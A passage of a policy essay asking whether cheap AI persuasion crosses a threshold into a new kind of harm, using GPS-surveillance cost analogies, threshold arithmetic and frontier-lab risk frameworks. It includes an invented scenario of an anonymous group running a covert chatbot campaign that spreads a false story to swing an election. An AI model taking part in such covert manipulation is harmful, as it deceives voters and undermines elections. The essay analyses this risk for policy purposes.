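OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its framework in April 2025. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The revised framework tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". A harm is net new if nobody could have caused it with earlier tools at that scale or for that cost, so this requirement is compatible with the threshold view. The last requirement is harder to reconcile with it,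 because a slow loss of public trust is not instantaneous and may be possible to remedy, even if only poorly. A company that requires harm to be as sudden or as permanent as a bomb's will probably conclude that persuasion doesn't qualify.

The removal came a few months before the first large experiments in which AI clearly outperformed campaign advertisements, and about a year before the contest in which it beat champion debaters. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a level in September 2025 for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. It reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached this level. Within six months, two leading companies with access to much the same research had disagreed about whether manipulation belonged on the list.

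### Jumps that depend on the measure

The measured size of a gain in efficiency can depend on the period chosen, as the cost of GPS tracking shows. *The Changing Cost of Surveillance* (Schneier, 2014) quotes Soltani as writing that tracking a car with a GPS device is 28 times cheaper than using officers, whereas the essay Soltani wrote with Bankston gives a figure of nearly 775. Both figures come from the same data, but the first is for one day of tracking and the second is for 28 days. The gain grows with time because the device costs the same $240 however long it stays on the car, while the cost of officers rises each day.

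For a short enough period, GPS fails the test altogether. Following a beeper costs $200 to set up and $105 an hour after that, so GPS becomes ten times cheaper only when:

200 + 105 × hours = 10 × 240, or after about 21 hours

For one day of tracking, GPS passes only narrowly, at 11 times cheaper than the beeper. Bankston and Soltani left out the cost of an agent's time studying the data. One hour of it would raise the GPS total to $290 and lower the ratio to 9.4, below the threshold. Study time hardly matters for 28 days of tracking, since GPS would still be 57 times cheaper after 20 hours of it.

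AI persuasion can also pass or fail a tenfold test, depending on what is measured. An AI conversation costs perhaps 15 to 170 times less than one with a paid person, so it would pass. Winning a voter through a chatbot would fail, because it costs $48 to $74 on generous assumptions, compared with $100 through an advertisement. The first atomic bombs would have passed on energy per kilogram but failed on energy per dollar.

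Whether a technique crosses the threshold also depends on what it is compared with. Bankston and Soltani compare each technique with the previous generation of technology. If three successive inventions each made persuasion five times cheaper, none would cross the threshold, although together they would have cut the cost by a factor of 125. Comparing each technique with the technology of a fixed year would avoid this problem.

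Scoring can create a jump too. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many apparently sudden gains in the abilities of language models came from marking answers as entirely right or entirely wrong. If a model has to get ten digits right and has the same chance with each:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
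| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model that improves steadily when scored on single digits can seem to jump from hopeless to good when scored on whole answers. That jump matters, because someone who needs a ten-digit bank account number can't use one with only nine correct digits. An election is also all or nothing, since a candidate either wins or loses. The best measure is therefore the one closest to the harm, and people should choose it before they see the results so that neither side can pick the measure that suits it.

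### A test in five steps

These cases suggest asking questions in a certain order to decide whether a gain in efficiency has become a difference in kind. Police tracking by GPS is a useful check on them, since the courts eventually decided that it needed a new rule.

| Step | Answer for GPS tracking |
|---|---|
| Name the constraint | Several agents had to follow each suspect |
| Measure what eroded it | The cost of 28 days fell from $184,800 to $240 |
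| Look for a bend in outcomes | The FBI could track more people at once than all its agents could have followed |
| Check whether defences improved equally | A driver may notice a car behind him, but not a device underneath his own |
| Ask whether existing rules still work | The old rule set no limit on tracking along public roads |

Subliminal advertising would have failed at the third step, because there was no good evidence that audiences did anything different.

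Manipulation needs a harder example, because people can answer it. Imagine a state where one party trails by 10,000 votes. An anonymous group that wants this party to win invents a story that its rivals will close the local hospital, and spreads it among people who would not otherwise have voted. All the numbers in this example are invented. Each person the group persuades adds one vote, so closing the gap costs:

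10,000 × $100 = $1 million, when each extra vote costs $100

10,000 × $1 = $10,000, when each extra vote costs $1

Money limits who can run a chatbot campaign. At $1 million, only the parties and a few rich donors can afford one, while at $10,000 a well-paid professional with a personal grievance can too. The second step is to check that the total cost has fallen. Cheaper computing would not be enough, because most of the money goes on getting people's attention. A fall from $100 to $1 would require a much cheaper way of reaching them, perhaps through a chatbot they already use.

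The trend in outcomes can change even when the number of manipulation campaigns grows smoothly. Suppose a tenfold fall in cost brings ten times as many campaigns across the country, and the election authority has enough staff to investigate 50 a year. Once there are more than 50 a year, the additional campaigns go uninvestigated.

| Cost per extra vote | Cost of closing the gap | Campaigns a year | Investigated | Not investigated |
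|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1 million | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $10 | $100,000 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| $1 | $10,000 | 200 | 50 | 150 |

Nothing seems to go wrong during the first tenfold fall, and anyone looking only at that period would conclude that the authority had the problem under control. The second fall overwhelms the authority. The threshold in this case depends on the number of investigators, not on the technology.

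The fourth step therefore has to consider how much spare capacity the defence has, as well as whether defences improved as much as attacks. If software let each investigator handle four times as many cases, the authority could deal with all 200, even though the cost of attacking had fallen a hundredfold. A defence with plenty of spare capacity can improve more slowly than attacks for a while, but one that is already full has to keep pace with them.

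The last step is to check whether the existing rules still prevent the wrong. If lying to voters in this way carries a fine of $500,000, a group that is certain to be caught loses far more than the $10,000 it spends. But if the authority can investigate only a quarter of the campaigns, the average penalty falls to $125,000, and a donor who thinks the election is worth $200,000 to him will take the risk. The law still describes the wrong correctly but no longer prevents it. More investigators might be enough to fix this, and a defender of the continuity view could easily accept that.

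### When a rival does the same

The rival party can also spend $10,000 at $1 a vote. If it persuades 10,000 other people who would have stayed at home, the gap is the same as before and the original winner still wins, so nobody has stolen the election. The election is still worse, because both sides have deceived people.

That result depends on the two sides having equal money. In an unequal case, the trailing side has $200,000 and its rival has $100,000. Both sides approach 40,000 people who will stay at home unless one side persuades them to vote for it. The two sides approach different people until they have enough money between them to reach everyone, and people who hear from both sides split evenly.

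| Cost per extra vote | Trailing side gains | Rival gains | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $10 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| $1 | 20,000 | 20,000 | None |

When persuasion is expensive, the richer side can't win enough votes to change the result. At $10 its extra money is enough to do so, but at $1 both sides can afford to reach everybody, so the extra money gives no advantage. The danger is greatest at the middle cost, so there is no single threshold with safety on one side and disaster on the other.

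Real voters may not split evenly, because the side that reaches them first or tells the more frightening story may do better. More importantly, the rival can reply only if it knows it is under attack. If it learns about the hospital story only after the election, the first group closes the gap for $10,000 unanswered. Secrecy may therefore matter more than price, and a rule that makes campaigns visible could restore the rival's ability to reply without limiting what anyone says.

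### False alarms and late responses

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but the public may suffer serious harm while they wait for conclusive data.

Conclusive data on elections could take a very long time. Suppose that polls typically miss the result by 3 percentage points in either direction, and that covert campaigns start to shift every result by 1 point towards the same party. The average error has to be about twice its margin of uncertainty before a statistician would take it seriously:

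1 = 2 × 3 ÷ √n, so n = 36 elections

At one election every four years, 36 elections would take more than 140 years. Many local races in a single year would provide the data sooner, but polls tend to miss in the same direction in all of them, so 36 races in one year provide much less information than 36 elections in different years. A government that relies on election results may never detect the threshold, even if it has been crossed. Evidence about investigators' workload or the price of reaching voters would come much sooner, though it is less direct.

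People may get used to the harm while they wait. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) argues that privacy law has this problem because it defines violations by social norms. Each new doorbell camera takes away a little privacy, people adapt, and the next loss seems normal. The same could happen with manipulation if courts compared each new technique with what voters already expected.

Wrongly deciding that a threshold has been crossed also does harm. A mistaken limit on persuasion gives the state more power over its citizens, because officials then decide which arguments are too effective, whereas a surveillance law that protects too much reduces that power by making a detective ask a judge for a warrant. Rules against manipulation could also hinder the use of AI to talk people out of conspiracy theories. This is a good reason to demand more evidence before restricting speech than before restricting the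 police.

But the same amount of evidence need not justify every response. Someone who wants to minimise the expected damage should act when:

probability that the threshold has been crossed > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + harm avoided)

Here the harm avoided is what the response would save if the threshold really had been crossed. The following values are invented.

| Response | Harm avoided | Cost of a false alarm | Act if the probability is above |
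|---|---|---|---|
| Let independent researchers test the models | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Make chatbots disclose that they want to persuade | 20 | 5 | 20% |
| Ban the technique | 50 | 50 | 50% |

A legislator who thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the threshold has been crossed should support the tests and the disclosure rule and vote against the ban. She doesn't have to settle whether manipulation has changed in kind before acting. The tests would also improve her estimate, which makes them more valuable than the table shows. If the harm would be very hard to undo, she should give it a larger value, which would lower the probability needed for a ban.

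An expiry date limits the harm done by a false alarm, since a measure that proves useless ends unless somebody makes the case for renewing it. It helps to write down in advance what will be measured, from which year, and what will happen if the figure passes a certain level. Someone outside the company should probably hold it to these terms. OpenAI may have had good reasons for dropping its persuasion category, but it set the threshold, measured its own models against it and decided by itself when to stop.
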